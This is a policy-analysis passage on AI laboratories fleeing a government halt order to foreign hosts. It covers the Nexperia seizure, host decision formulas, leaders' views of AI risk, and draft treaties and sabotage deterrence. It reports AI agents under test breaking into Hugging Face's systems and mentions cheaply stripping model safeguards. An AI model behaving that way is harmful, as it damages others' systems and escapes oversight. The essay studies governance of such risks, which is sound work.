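In 2025 the Netherlands, one of the world's better-governed countries, took partial control of Nexperia, a foreign-owned maker of basic chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech had bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

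On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister invoked a 1952 law that no minister had used before. Under the order, Nexperia could not change its assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff for a year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The minister could also block or reverse company decisions (Government of the Netherlands, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). Officials were concerned that Nexperia's intellectual property might go to China (Dutch News, *Minister to brief parliament on “historic” takeover at Nexperia*, 2025).

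In October an Amsterdam court suspended Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, as chief executive of Nexperia and put nearly all of Wingtech's voting rights in Nexperia under an independent administrator. Washington had already placed Wingtech on the Entity List. Jacobs reports in *Dutch government hands chipmaker Nexperia back to Chinese owner after political standoff* that American officials had warned the Dutch that further measures were likely if Zhang stayed.

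China retaliated by blocking exports from Nexperia's plant there, and Honda had to stop making some cars (The Independent, *Court orders investigation into China-owned chipmaker Nexperia*). About 70% of Nexperia's shipments had come from its Dongguan plant (Yicai Global, *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026). Beijing later lifted the block, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order, citing China's "show of goodwill" (Government of the Netherlands, *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act*, 2025). But Wingtech did not get the company back, because the court's measures remained in force.

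By then the company was splitting in two. Nexperia lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries and recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). The Chinese arm said the Dutch head office had interrupted its supply of wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut. *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, quotes the Chinese arm's claim that it reached mass production on 12-inch wafers within 11 months of the cutoff.

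| Part of the business | Who controlled it in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Dutch head office and operations outside China | Nexperia's managers, overseen by court-appointed officials |
| Five Chinese subsidiaries | Wingtech and local managers, according to those officials |
| Wingtech's shares in Nexperia | Wingtech owned them, but an administrator held nearly all the votes |

Each side has used its own courts. Wingtech sued in Dongguan in May 2026, seeking 8 billion yuan and the return of control. The court froze 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related company, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia and let the officials look for outside investors, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says it could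 be fined up to €300 million. It calls the officials' plans "expropriation", which they deny.

The Nexperia case suggests that good government only partly protects against capture, although Nexperia was not fleeing a halt order. Wingtech could contest every step in court and still owns its shares, but it has lacked control of the company for more than a year. The American pressure in the case also matters, because if Washington wanted a sheltered laboratory stopped, a host might take over the laboratory and offer to supervise it instead of expelling it.

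When Nexperia split, one half was left short of factories and the other short of wafers. If an AI company split the same way, each half could have a complete copy of the model.

### What the risk of capture does to each side's decision

The prospect of capture makes a project more attractive to its host. In the earlier example, a rich state that relies on American chips and protection accepted the project if q, the chance of a $20 billion punishment, was below 17.5%. If the state also expected to gain control of weights worth another $3 billion, it would accept if q was below 32.5%. The $3 billion should include only what control adds to the access the project had already promised.

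For the project, let W be the value of continuing abroad, c the chance that the host captures everything, M the cost of leaving and H what the owners could keep by obeying the order at home. Moving makes sense if

(1 − c) × W − M > H

Suppose, with invented figures, that W is $50 billion, M is $10 billion and H is $20 billion. The owners should move only if c is below 40%. If they expect to lose everything at home, H is zero and they should move at any c below 80%. A home state can therefore make a risky host much less attractive by leaving a halted laboratory with permitted work and valuable shares.

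The calculation assumes that the owners care about money. Founders who mainly want a particular system built might accept the host taking over the project if they expected it to finish the system.

### Remedies and their costs

A project could spread across several hosts so that no single government could take everything, but a large training run needs its chips close together. Keeping a full copy of the weights in each country would also give more governments something to take. If each host had only part of the system, any one of them could stop the work, and the home state would need to persuade only the most nervous host to do so.

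A foreign guarantor could commit to punishing the host if it broke its promises to the project. The guarantor would have to be strong enough to deter the host and willing to offend the project's home state. China might qualify in some cases, but it would want something in return, perhaps the model weights.

A project that kept its researchers outside the host state would have Arm's main advantage, because the host would still need them for the next model. But the country where they lived could arrest them, extradite them or enforce the halt order itself. If they stayed in the home state, they would be directly subject to that order.

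The project could also hand over each new model only after the host had delivered chips or money. This might work for a while, but it would also give the host a reason to recruit insiders early, while the project still had more to offer.

### A second owner

Capture could put a powerful model in the hands of people who know much less about it than its developers do. A host that took the weights without the team might not learn which safety tests the model had failed, or which tasks the developers had decided never to give it. The host might also remove safeguards that got in the way of military or intelligence work. Qi and colleagues' experiment showed that removing safeguards can be very cheap.

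A government that took over the project could be more careful than the founders, particularly if they had fled to avoid a safety order. It might shut down a dangerous training run that they would have continued. But after quarrelling with other states over the model, it would also be under pressure to get some use out of it. And if it had copied the weights secretly, it could not easily ask outside experts to test them.

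Secret copying would also make a halt harder to restore. Even if the home state persuaded the founders to return and surrender their weights, the host could still keep its copy, and the founders might not know it existed.

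## Surveys and statements on how dangerous leaders think AI is

Before a government bargains with an AI project, it has to decide whether it wants the project in its country. If its leaders expect the work to end in catastrophe, they should refuse any offer. If they think the home state is exaggerating the danger in order to protect established companies, they may see the halt order as a chance to gain a valuable business.

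In the host's decision rule, D (the expected harm from the AI) should include only harm that the host could avoid by refusing. For a single possible catastrophe,

D = (p₁ − p₀) × L

where p₁ is the chance of the catastrophe if the host accepts the project, p₀ is the chance if it refuses, and L is what the catastrophe would cost the host. The table uses invented figures. L is $1 trillion, the project is worth $4 billion to the host, and punishment by other states would cost $20 billion.

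| What the host believes | p₁ | p₀ | D | Accepts if the chance of punishment is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project is dangerous, and a refusal would probably end it | 2% | 0.5% | $15bn | never |
| The project is just as dangerous, but another host would take it | 2% | 1.9% | $1bn | below 15% |
| The danger is a pretext | 0% | 0% | $0 | below 20% |

A government can therefore be very worried about AI and still accept the project, if it thinks that refusing would change nothing.

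### Who has been asked

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* comes closest to a worldwide survey of elites, because some of its respondents work in government. Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). The broadest surveys of the general public are the Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) and *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG.

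| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | Over 1,300 people in business, government, universities and civil society, 2025 | How severe would various global risks be? | Harm from AI ranked 30th over two years and 5th over ten |
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 researchers published at leading AI venues, 2023 | How likely are outcomes as bad as human extinction? | 38–51%, depending on the wording, put the chance at 10% or more |
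| Pew | About 28,000 adults in 24 countries, plus Americans, 2025 | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | In the median country, 34% more concerned and 16% more excited |
| Melbourne and KPMG | Over 48,000 people in 47 countries, 2024–25 | Does AI need regulation? | 70% said yes |

Only the survey of researchers included a question about catastrophe. Respondents who worry about AI in daily life may be thinking of jobs or fake videos, and the World Economic Forum's category also covers ordinary harms. All four surveys predate the AI incidents of summer 2026.

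Surveys of officials are rarer. Hatz and colleagues surveyed local policymakers in the United States in 2022 and 2023. Many expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and most supported federal oversight of it. But local officials would have no say in whether to shelter an AI laboratory. No published survey appears to have asked officials in the Gulf or Southeast Asia, or senior officials in China, how likely they think an AI catastrophe is.

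Public opinion is a poor substitute for evidence of what leaders think. A few members of the ruling family would decide whether to accept a project in Abu Dhabi, and the Communist Party leadership would decide in Beijing. Voters matter more in Argentina, but mainly because they could replace a government that had already accepted the project. The main evidence left is leaders' public statements, and leaders usually have an audience to please when they make them.

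### Emirati officials

At a 2023 conference in Abu Dhabi, Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister for AI since 2017, compared over-regulation of AI to the Ottoman Empire's rejection of the printing press (Hetzner, 2023, *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers*). He said calligraphers feared for their jobs, religious scholars feared fake Qurans, and the sultan's advisers wanted to ban the press, see what it did to other societies and then reconsider. By his account, the ban lasted 200 years and the region fell behind.

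Historians doubt much of this story. The evidence for the sultan's decree is thin, and Jewish printers were working in Istanbul from the 1490s. But the story shows what Al Olama fears. He thinks the advice he attributes to the sultan's advisers ruined a civilisation, and that advice is close to a modern call to halt AI. A year later he told El Español that if Europe regulates, "we accelerate the technology" (*El ministro de inteligencia artificial de Emiratos*, 2024).

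He has been more cautious recently. In October 2026 he called for governments to set a firm deadline for global AI rules, starting with autonomous weapons. But he said of slowing AI down, "That train has left the station," according to Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026). Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to the UAE's president, had said a week earlier that "nobody is going to slow down". These remarks fit the middle row of the table. An official who thinks others will build dangerous AI anyway has little reason to turn it away.

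Al Bannai also wants independent bodies to test frontier models, because he does not think developers should certify their own work. He called a country that cannot control a model's weights "a hostage", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances* (2026). A laboratory that moved to Abu Dhabi should therefore expect its hosts to ask for its weights, and they could cite safety as the reason.

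### Argentina's offer

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has come closest to advertising his country as a compute haven. In 2024 his adviser Demian Reidel told the *Financial Times* that investing in Argentina would protect technology companies from growing regulatory risk in the United States and Europe. He expected them to start moving staff out of Europe and promised to welcome them, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Javier Milei quer fazer da Argentina um polo de IA* (2024).

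Milei treats the danger as a pretext for state control. He told the United Nations in September 2026 that people use dystopian scenarios to spread fear and encourage such control, according to Río Negro's *Carrera por la Inteligencia Artificial*. In New York the same month, he said that the West "scares us with Terminator to subject us to Big Brother", according to Política Argentina's *Milei mezcló a Astroboy y Terminator con cultura oriental y occidental* (2026). He has also promised not to regulate AI preventively and offered AI companies limited liability and tax breaks.

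Very little has come of this so far. In October 2025 OpenAI and an Argentine company, Sur Energy, signed a letter of intent to explore a large data centre. The government announced up to 500 megawatts and $25 billion of investment two weeks before legislative elections. At the rate in the earlier training example, that much power could run about 350,000 H100s. Seven months later, the economy ministry admitted that it had issued no resolution to implement the plan, according to Perfil's *Sin rastros de Stargate*. OpenAI now describes itself as only a potential buyer of the computing power, and Sur Energy has said that the next step is up to OpenAI, according to El Destape's *Milei apuesta por la IA*.

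Other plans are at a similarly early stage. Green Capital, a Polish energy company, wants to build a $3 billion data centre in Patagonia, but it has no customer and does not expect to start construction until around 2028. A bill that would cut corporate tax from 25% to 15% for large AI projects still needs Senate approval. For now Argentina has only small data centres, mostly in Buenos Aires, according to The Economic Times' *Centros de datos a hiperescala*.

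The lack of rules may even be deterring investors. A senior official told the Associated Press that companies were waiting for Argentina to settle how they could use copyrighted works and send personal data abroad (*Argentina's Milei pitches a regulation-free AI haven*). Some investors are also waiting for the 2027 presidential election, because a new government could reverse Milei's policies. A laboratory fleeing regulation would face the same risk, and it could not easily return home if Milei lost.

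Milei thinks AI poses little danger, but that would not be enough to make him defy the United States. At the United Nations he said that he fully shared President Trump's view that the West should lead in AI (Infobae, *Javier Milei prometió en la ONU no regular la IA*, 2026). In 2025 the US Treasury supported Argentina's currency with a $20 billion swap line. Milei would probably find it much easier to welcome a laboratory halted by the EU than one halted by Trump.

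### What Chinese leaders fear

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article on AI risks in the magazine of the country's internet regulator. He listed six:

- hostile forces could use AI to spread rumours and threaten the political system;
- AI makes cyberattacks easier and cheaper;
- foreign spies can gather more secrets;
- countries that lead in AI can use export controls and closed technology to hold others back;
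- opaque or biased algorithms could disrupt society, faster than the law can adapt;
- AI is changing warfare.

Some of these six dangers could threaten the survival of Communist Party rule, but none is an AI system escaping human control. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) describes the article as mainly about political control, technological independence and rivalry with other states. Chen called AI the main battlefield of global technological competition. His remedies included better monitoring of risks, but also more research on chips and other core technologies, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

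A security minister can be expected to write about spies and enemies, but other Chinese officials do mention losing control of AI. The 2025 edition of China's AI safety governance framework made preventing this a guiding principle, and regulators published a third edition in September 2026. In July, President Xi Jinping asked how people should live with machines once they "begin to think", according to the People's Daily.

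Chen's list gives Beijing reasons to watch a Western laboratory closely, but not many to stop its work.

### Singapore's safety research

Singapore has done more than most possible hosts to study the dangers. In 2024 it made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. In 2025 it brought together researchers from 11 countries, including the United States and China, to agree on priorities for safety research. The resulting *Singapore Consensus* covers methods for testing powerful systems and for keeping control of them.

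The sums are modest. The centre began in 2022 with S$50 million, and the government plans to spend more than S$1 billion on public AI research by 2030, including some on safety. Singapore relies mostly on voluntary guidance for AI developers, and it isn't training a frontier model that it might have to stop. But unlike many small states, it has experts, through its safety work, who could tell ministers what a fleeing project was building.

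### Telling belief from posture

A minister can warn about AI at no cost, so money, inspections and limits on a country's own companies are better evidence of belief.

| Government | Spending on safety | Outside inspection | Limits on its own AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A publicly funded institute | Joint tests with foreign institutes | Mostly voluntary |
| UAE | Safeguards for AI agents, including a product called AgentGuard | US checks on the use of G42's chips, not on model safety | Binding limits on agents in government |
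| China | Public research and technical standards | None known by foreigners, despite the incident channel with Washington | Mandatory review before public release |
| Argentina | None known | None known | A promise not to regulate in advance |

The Emirati government has ruled out AI agents for about 30% of its services because it considers errors there too risky, and no agent may make a decision that affects someone's livelihood. Every federal AI agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions. These measures suggest that officials take the risk of AI errors seriously, but the rules govern how ministries use AI and would not stop a laboratory from training a dangerous model.

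China restrains its companies most, but its reviews also enforce censorship, so they don't clearly show concern about catastrophe. None of the four governments is known to have stopped a domestic company's large training run for safety reasons. If one did so despite real harm to its own industry, that would be stronger evidence of such concern than any speech.

States can also accept inspection to get technology. In 2009 the UAE gave up the right to enrich uranium under an agreement with the United States and opened its nuclear programme to close international inspection. In return it could buy reactors and fuel. The UAE might accept safety inspectors in its data centres for the same reason, even if its leaders don't believe that AI is especially dangerous.

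### Would an accident change their minds?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research organisation METR. By September, the heads of leading American AI companies were calling for slower development.

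Officials in the possible host states changed their views much less. In January, Milei called fears of dystopian scenarios "nonsense", according to ABC Color's *Milei sobre la IA* (2026), and he expressed the same view at the United Nations in September. Chen's article did not mention the American calls to slow down. When CNBC asked Al Olama about recent breaches involving the laboratories, he said that people were greatly exaggerating what AI systems could do, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. He said the UAE would not slow down, though it wanted companies held accountable.

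Al Olama said in October that if an AI system escaped its test environment and harmed people, regaining the public's trust would take a long time, according to The National's *'Minimise catastrophes'* (2026). He spoke of this as something that had not yet happened, so he evidently did not count the attack on Hugging Face, which damaged a foreign company's systems but is not known to have hurt anyone.

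Even a deadly accident might not lead governments to agree. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, Germany brought forward the closure of its reactors, while the UAE began building its first one the following year. The UAE's leaders could tell themselves that their reactors were newer and that the Gulf coast was less exposed to tsunamis. A state hosting an AI project could similarly blame an AI accident on a careless company, or on a problem with a safeguard that the project it hosted did not need.

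Alarm in the home state could even make a project more attractive to a host state. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb and urged him to start a Soviet programme. Spies gave Moscow much better evidence, but Flyorov had inferred from the silence alone that the work was valuable, and an order to halt an AI project would be far more conspicuous than that silence.

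Chen's article shows some of the same reasoning. He cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that AI had transformed hacking, according to a long extract on the Chinese finance site JRJ. He presented this as a threat to China's infrastructure, but a security minister who believes it would also want such a model for his own country.

A home state that wanted to discourage hosts would therefore need to explain a halt carefully. If it said only that a model was extremely powerful, it would make the model more attractive to them. It would do better to show that the developers could not control the system, ideally by letting the host's scientists see the test results. This might work with Singapore, which has experts who could judge the results. It would be less likely to persuade Milei, who already expects governments to invent such dangers.

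## Draft treaties and coalitions and how they would treat a host

A government that does not fear a fleeing AI project may still turn it away because of what other states threaten or offer. Researchers have drafted a treaty to halt advanced AI training worldwide, and others have described how rival powers could deter one another by sabotage. Other proposals would reward cooperative states with chips and investment, and several possible hosts already belong to one American-led group, Pax Silica.

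### A draft agreement to halt AI training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that fears human extinction if developers build superintelligence (AI far better than people at all mental tasks) too soon. The United States and China would lead the coalition and would at first be the only members of its executive council. Scher and colleagues admit that there is no political will for such a treaty.

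They want it to cover every country because a partial halt would not last long. By their estimate, an American pause might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a joint pause with China perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. A host that took in a frontier laboratory would shorten that time, because the laboratory would bring its know-how.

The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. At the speed assumed in the earlier training example, 750 chips would pass that limit in about 39 days. Members would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared, monitored sites.

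| Matter | Host that joins | Host that stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Buying AI chips | Normally approved, then tracked | Normally refused |
| Buying chip-making machines | Only if the whole council agrees | Normally refused |
| Running existing models | Allowed at monitored sites | Members would try to deny it the chips |
| Sheltering a halted project | Forbidden | Grounds for sanctions and, as a last resort, attack |
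| Surprise inspections | Access within 24 hours, at most 20 times a year | No duty to admit inspectors, but members may spy on it |
| Leaving the treaty | A year's notice, and surrender or destruction of large clusters | Does not apply |

Members could not fund, host, supervise or teach prohibited research. Scher and colleagues had in mind a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third. All three governments would have to stop the work, so a project could not escape by splitting itself among them. The draft also treats any unauthorised training run above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a host could not defend itself by arguing that the project was building something harmless.

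The rules are weaker for a finished model. Two eight-chip servers could hold the trillion-weight model in the earlier example, though they could serve only about 20 people at once. Together they would contain exactly 16 H100s and so escape monitoring. A member could not lawfully split a larger cluster into such pairs, but Scher and colleagues concede that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. They also warn that if someone has already trained a dangerous model, governments would need more invasive controls on running it.

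Under the draft, if sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans failed, members could sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its hardware. They could skip the milder steps in an emergency. The draft forbids using such an attack to annex territory or change a government, and members would have to stop attacking once the host handed over or destroyed the chips.

A surprise inspection would need the consent of both the United States and China, but any member could decide on its own to attack, and the council would review the attack afterwards. This seems the wrong way round, because a government that could not get an inspection approved might resort to sabotage over suspicions that an inspection could have disproved.

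The legal basis is also doubtful. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Many international lawyers would not accept that a training run comes close to an armed attack, and a host outside the treaty would never have agreed to this reading.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. The three writers call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

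If one great power tried to build superintelligence first, its rivals would have reason to fear that it could gain control over them or release an AI that nobody controlled. They would therefore threaten to disrupt the project, first by secretly sabotaging its training runs and perhaps eventually by striking its data centres. Each power would hold back because it expected the others to disrupt its project. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

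A small host would be less able than a great power to deter sabotage, because it could seldom threaten comparable damage in return. It might also face sabotage from states other than the project's home state. If an American laboratory moved to Abu Dhabi, for example, China might suspect that the United States had arranged the move to continue its own work in secret. Singapore, as a city-state, could not follow the advice to build far from a city.

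Hendrycks and colleagues group "small pariah states" with terrorists as rogue actors and want other countries to keep advanced chips away from them. Under this strategy, North Korea, for instance, would face a chip blockade whether or not it sheltered an AI project, so it would have little to gain by refusing one.

Sabotage could destroy a project before the host had gained much from it. If v is the chance of this and Z is the other damage the host would suffer, the host's decision rule becomes

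(1 − v) × (R + K) − D − v × Z > q × S

In the earlier example, a rich state that was the last willing host gained $8 billion from the project and expected $0.5 billion of harm from the AI. It accepted if the chance of a $20 billion punishment was below 37.5%. If sabotage has a 40% chance of succeeding, and success would cost the host the $8 billion gain plus another $5 billion, the host should accept only if the chance of punishment is below 11.5%.

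The host can make this calculation only if it knows about the threat. Secret sabotage can stop one project without deterring the next host, and engineers may mistake it for an ordinary fault. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, but Iran kept enriching uranium.

### Coalitions that offer chips and investment

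*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), by the same researchers as the Carnegie data-centre model discussed earlier, proposes that democracies cooperate in a loose network, without a formal organisation or agreement on every AI policy. Members could get preferential access to American chips, faster approval of investments in one another's data centres, and common rules on security and outside testing. The chip terms would resemble the abandoned diffusion rule, but the United States might negotiate them with its allies instead of imposing them.

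The coalition would aim to keep most AI development in democracies, not to halt it. Its members would therefore promise nothing about fleeing projects unless it added a rule about them. If it did, a country such as Canada or Japan could lose its favourable chip terms by sheltering such a project. The threat would be weaker for the Gulf monarchies, which would have less to lose as second-class members. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to keep working with these monarchies but not to depend on them too heavily, partly because of their ties to China.

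The US State Department launched the Pax Silica coalition in December 2025 to secure supplies of the minerals, energy, chips and other goods that AI needs. It began with seven countries and had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) by ITIF, a Washington technology think tank. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reported that members in June included Argentina, India, Kazakhstan, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the European Union.

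A UAE minister quoted in The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026) said the attractions of joining include faster American approval of the UAE's investments and access to technology that many countries lack. The United States has also planned a scheme called Pax Pass, which would speed members' shipments of AI goods through Panama.

Pax Silica's obligations are vague. When reporters pressed Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs the group, in December 2025, he gave few details beyond information sharing. An analyst quoted in Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* called the pact largely symbolic. ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026) reported that it still rested on declarations of principle in June 2026.

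Ten members, including Qatar, Singapore and the UAE, went a little further on 15 November by signing the San Francisco Declaration. They reaffirmed the importance of cooperating to enforce one another's policies on sensitive technology, according to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They were concerned about technology "whose theft, illicit transfer, or acquisition by hostile actors" could give an enemy a military advantage, as quoted in The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026).

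If a laboratory took its weights to Abu Dhabi in breach of an American export order, Washington could reasonably cite this declaration. Its case would be weaker if it had only ordered the laboratory to stop training for safety reasons, since the laboratory might not be hostile to anybody. The members plan to set up five working groups, which could make the commitment more precise. For now, a host that broke the commitment would mainly risk its good standing in Washington, on which its chip licences may depend.

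### A host with an American military base

American forces use bases in Qatar and the UAE. If the US government wanted an AI lab in either country closed, it would almost certainly withhold chips and services before it considered bombing a building near its own troops.

The United States punished Turkey, an ally, for buying Russian air-defence missiles. After the first deliveries in 2019, it removed Turkey from its F-35 fighter programme, and in 2020 it imposed sanctions on the Turkish arms-procurement agency. But US forces kept using the Turkish air base at Incirlik, and Turkey kept the missiles for years. An ally that sheltered an AI project might expect a similarly painful but limited punishment.

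The MIRI draft would run into more trouble if China wanted the project stopped and the United States did not. Washington could block an inspection of its ally, and China could then decide to sabotage or attack the site. The draft would require the United States not to treat a measured attack as a provocation, even if it happened near an American base. An American president seems very unlikely to accept this, and an ally would be very unlikely to feel safe if one did.

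A better version would let either council member order an inspection of a suspicious site without the other's consent. Allies would lose some privacy, but an inspection would harm them much less than a strike would.

### A host with nuclear weapons

Scher and colleagues cite attacks on Iraq and Iran as their precedents for military action, but neither country had nuclear weapons. Their example of a nuclear-armed state is North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its programme despite United Nations sanctions. A host with nuclear weapons could reasonably doubt that anyone would bomb its data centre.

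Such a host might also expect economic punishment to fade. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan after their nuclear tests in 1998, but lifted most of them after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it wanted both countries' help.

Withholding chips is a more believable threat because it does not risk a war. Russia and North Korea already have too few chips for frontier training, and India, Britain and France depend heavily on American ones. Covert sabotage would remain possible, though a nuclear-armed state might retaliate if it identified the culprit.

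China is the exception, because it makes its own chips and would sit on the treaty's council. If China or the United States sheltered a forbidden project, it could veto an inspection and any penalty. The treaty would then have collapsed in practice, and the other power would probably resume training.

### Several small hosts acting together

Suppose five small countries, each with 40,000 H100s, agree to shelter one project. They have 200,000 chips between them, but frontier training needs chips close together, so a 5×10^26 FLOP run would still take about a year at any one site, as in the earlier training example. Better methods of training across distant sites would help the five hosts, which is one reason the MIRI draft would ban research on such methods.

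Cooperation would help the hosts more in bargaining. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare a bloc of computing hosts to OPEC, the group of oil exporters. They think even a single-digit percentage of the world's computing power could give a bloc leverage if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline. The hosts could cut the power to American-owned data centres on their soil, but they would lose the income from those centres.

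The bloc would also be more expensive to punish. In an invented example, other states would lose $3 billion in trade for each host they punished, and stopping the project is worth $12 billion to them. Punishing four hosts would cost no more than that, but punishing five would cost $15 billion. The hosts, however, would have to trust one another. Offering chips to the first country to leave might break up the group, but the last-haven problem makes it safer to offer all five the same terms at once. The MIRI draft comes close to this, since every state that accepts monitoring is promised chips.

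### Why threats might backfire

A host that lost its American chips might turn to China for replacements. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that middle powers could make their own arrangements with Beijing, or with one another, if the United States does not lead a coalition. France and the UAE are already pursuing a joint data-centre venture worth more than $30 billion. Critics of the EU's decision to join Pax Silica also objected to American control, arguing that joining would tie Europe to American technology and export controls, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact*.

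The MIRI draft would make China a joint leader with the United States, so a host threatened by both would have no comparable supplier to turn to. If the coalition is led by the United States alone, its best protection against China supplying a host is at present China's own shortage of chips, which may not last.

Threats of force deter nobody if other states do not believe them, and carrying one out may start a war. The Iranian attacks of March 2026 showed that data centres are vulnerable, but Iran was already fighting the United States. A government would find it much harder to attack a country at peace over suspicions about what some computers there were doing. Those suspicions could also be wrong, as US claims about Iraq's weapons were in 2003.

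Scher and colleagues reply that the threat has to be explicit because some leaders may expect superintelligence to benefit them. They add that writing the threat into the treaty makes it possible to spell out when an attack is acceptable, which may help prevent misuse. This is a fair argument for telling a host exactly what would provoke an attack, but it does not make an attack on a nuclear-armed state or a close ally much more believable.

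### Asking others to refuse while racing

A home state would struggle to persuade others to reject a project if its own laboratories were doing similar work. The United States has made this harder for itself. In June 2026, nearly three dozen countries signed a Pax Silica declaration committing them to favour pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Helberg said then that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". If Washington later ordered a laboratory to halt, Argentina could cite his statement to justify taking it in.

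The same complaint applies to the strategy of Hendrycks and his co-authors, which encourages states to compete in AI while denying chips to pariahs. One reply is that unequal rules can still attract wide support. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, yet it has 191 parties, partly because it promised the others access to peaceful nuclear technology. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three acquired nuclear weapons.

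The MIRI draft avoids the complaint by stopping American and Chinese training too, but this would require America to give up its lead in AI. A government unwilling to do that could instead ask other states to refuse a single project, show them the evidence that the project was unsafe, and promise to stop any domestic laboratory that failed the same tests.
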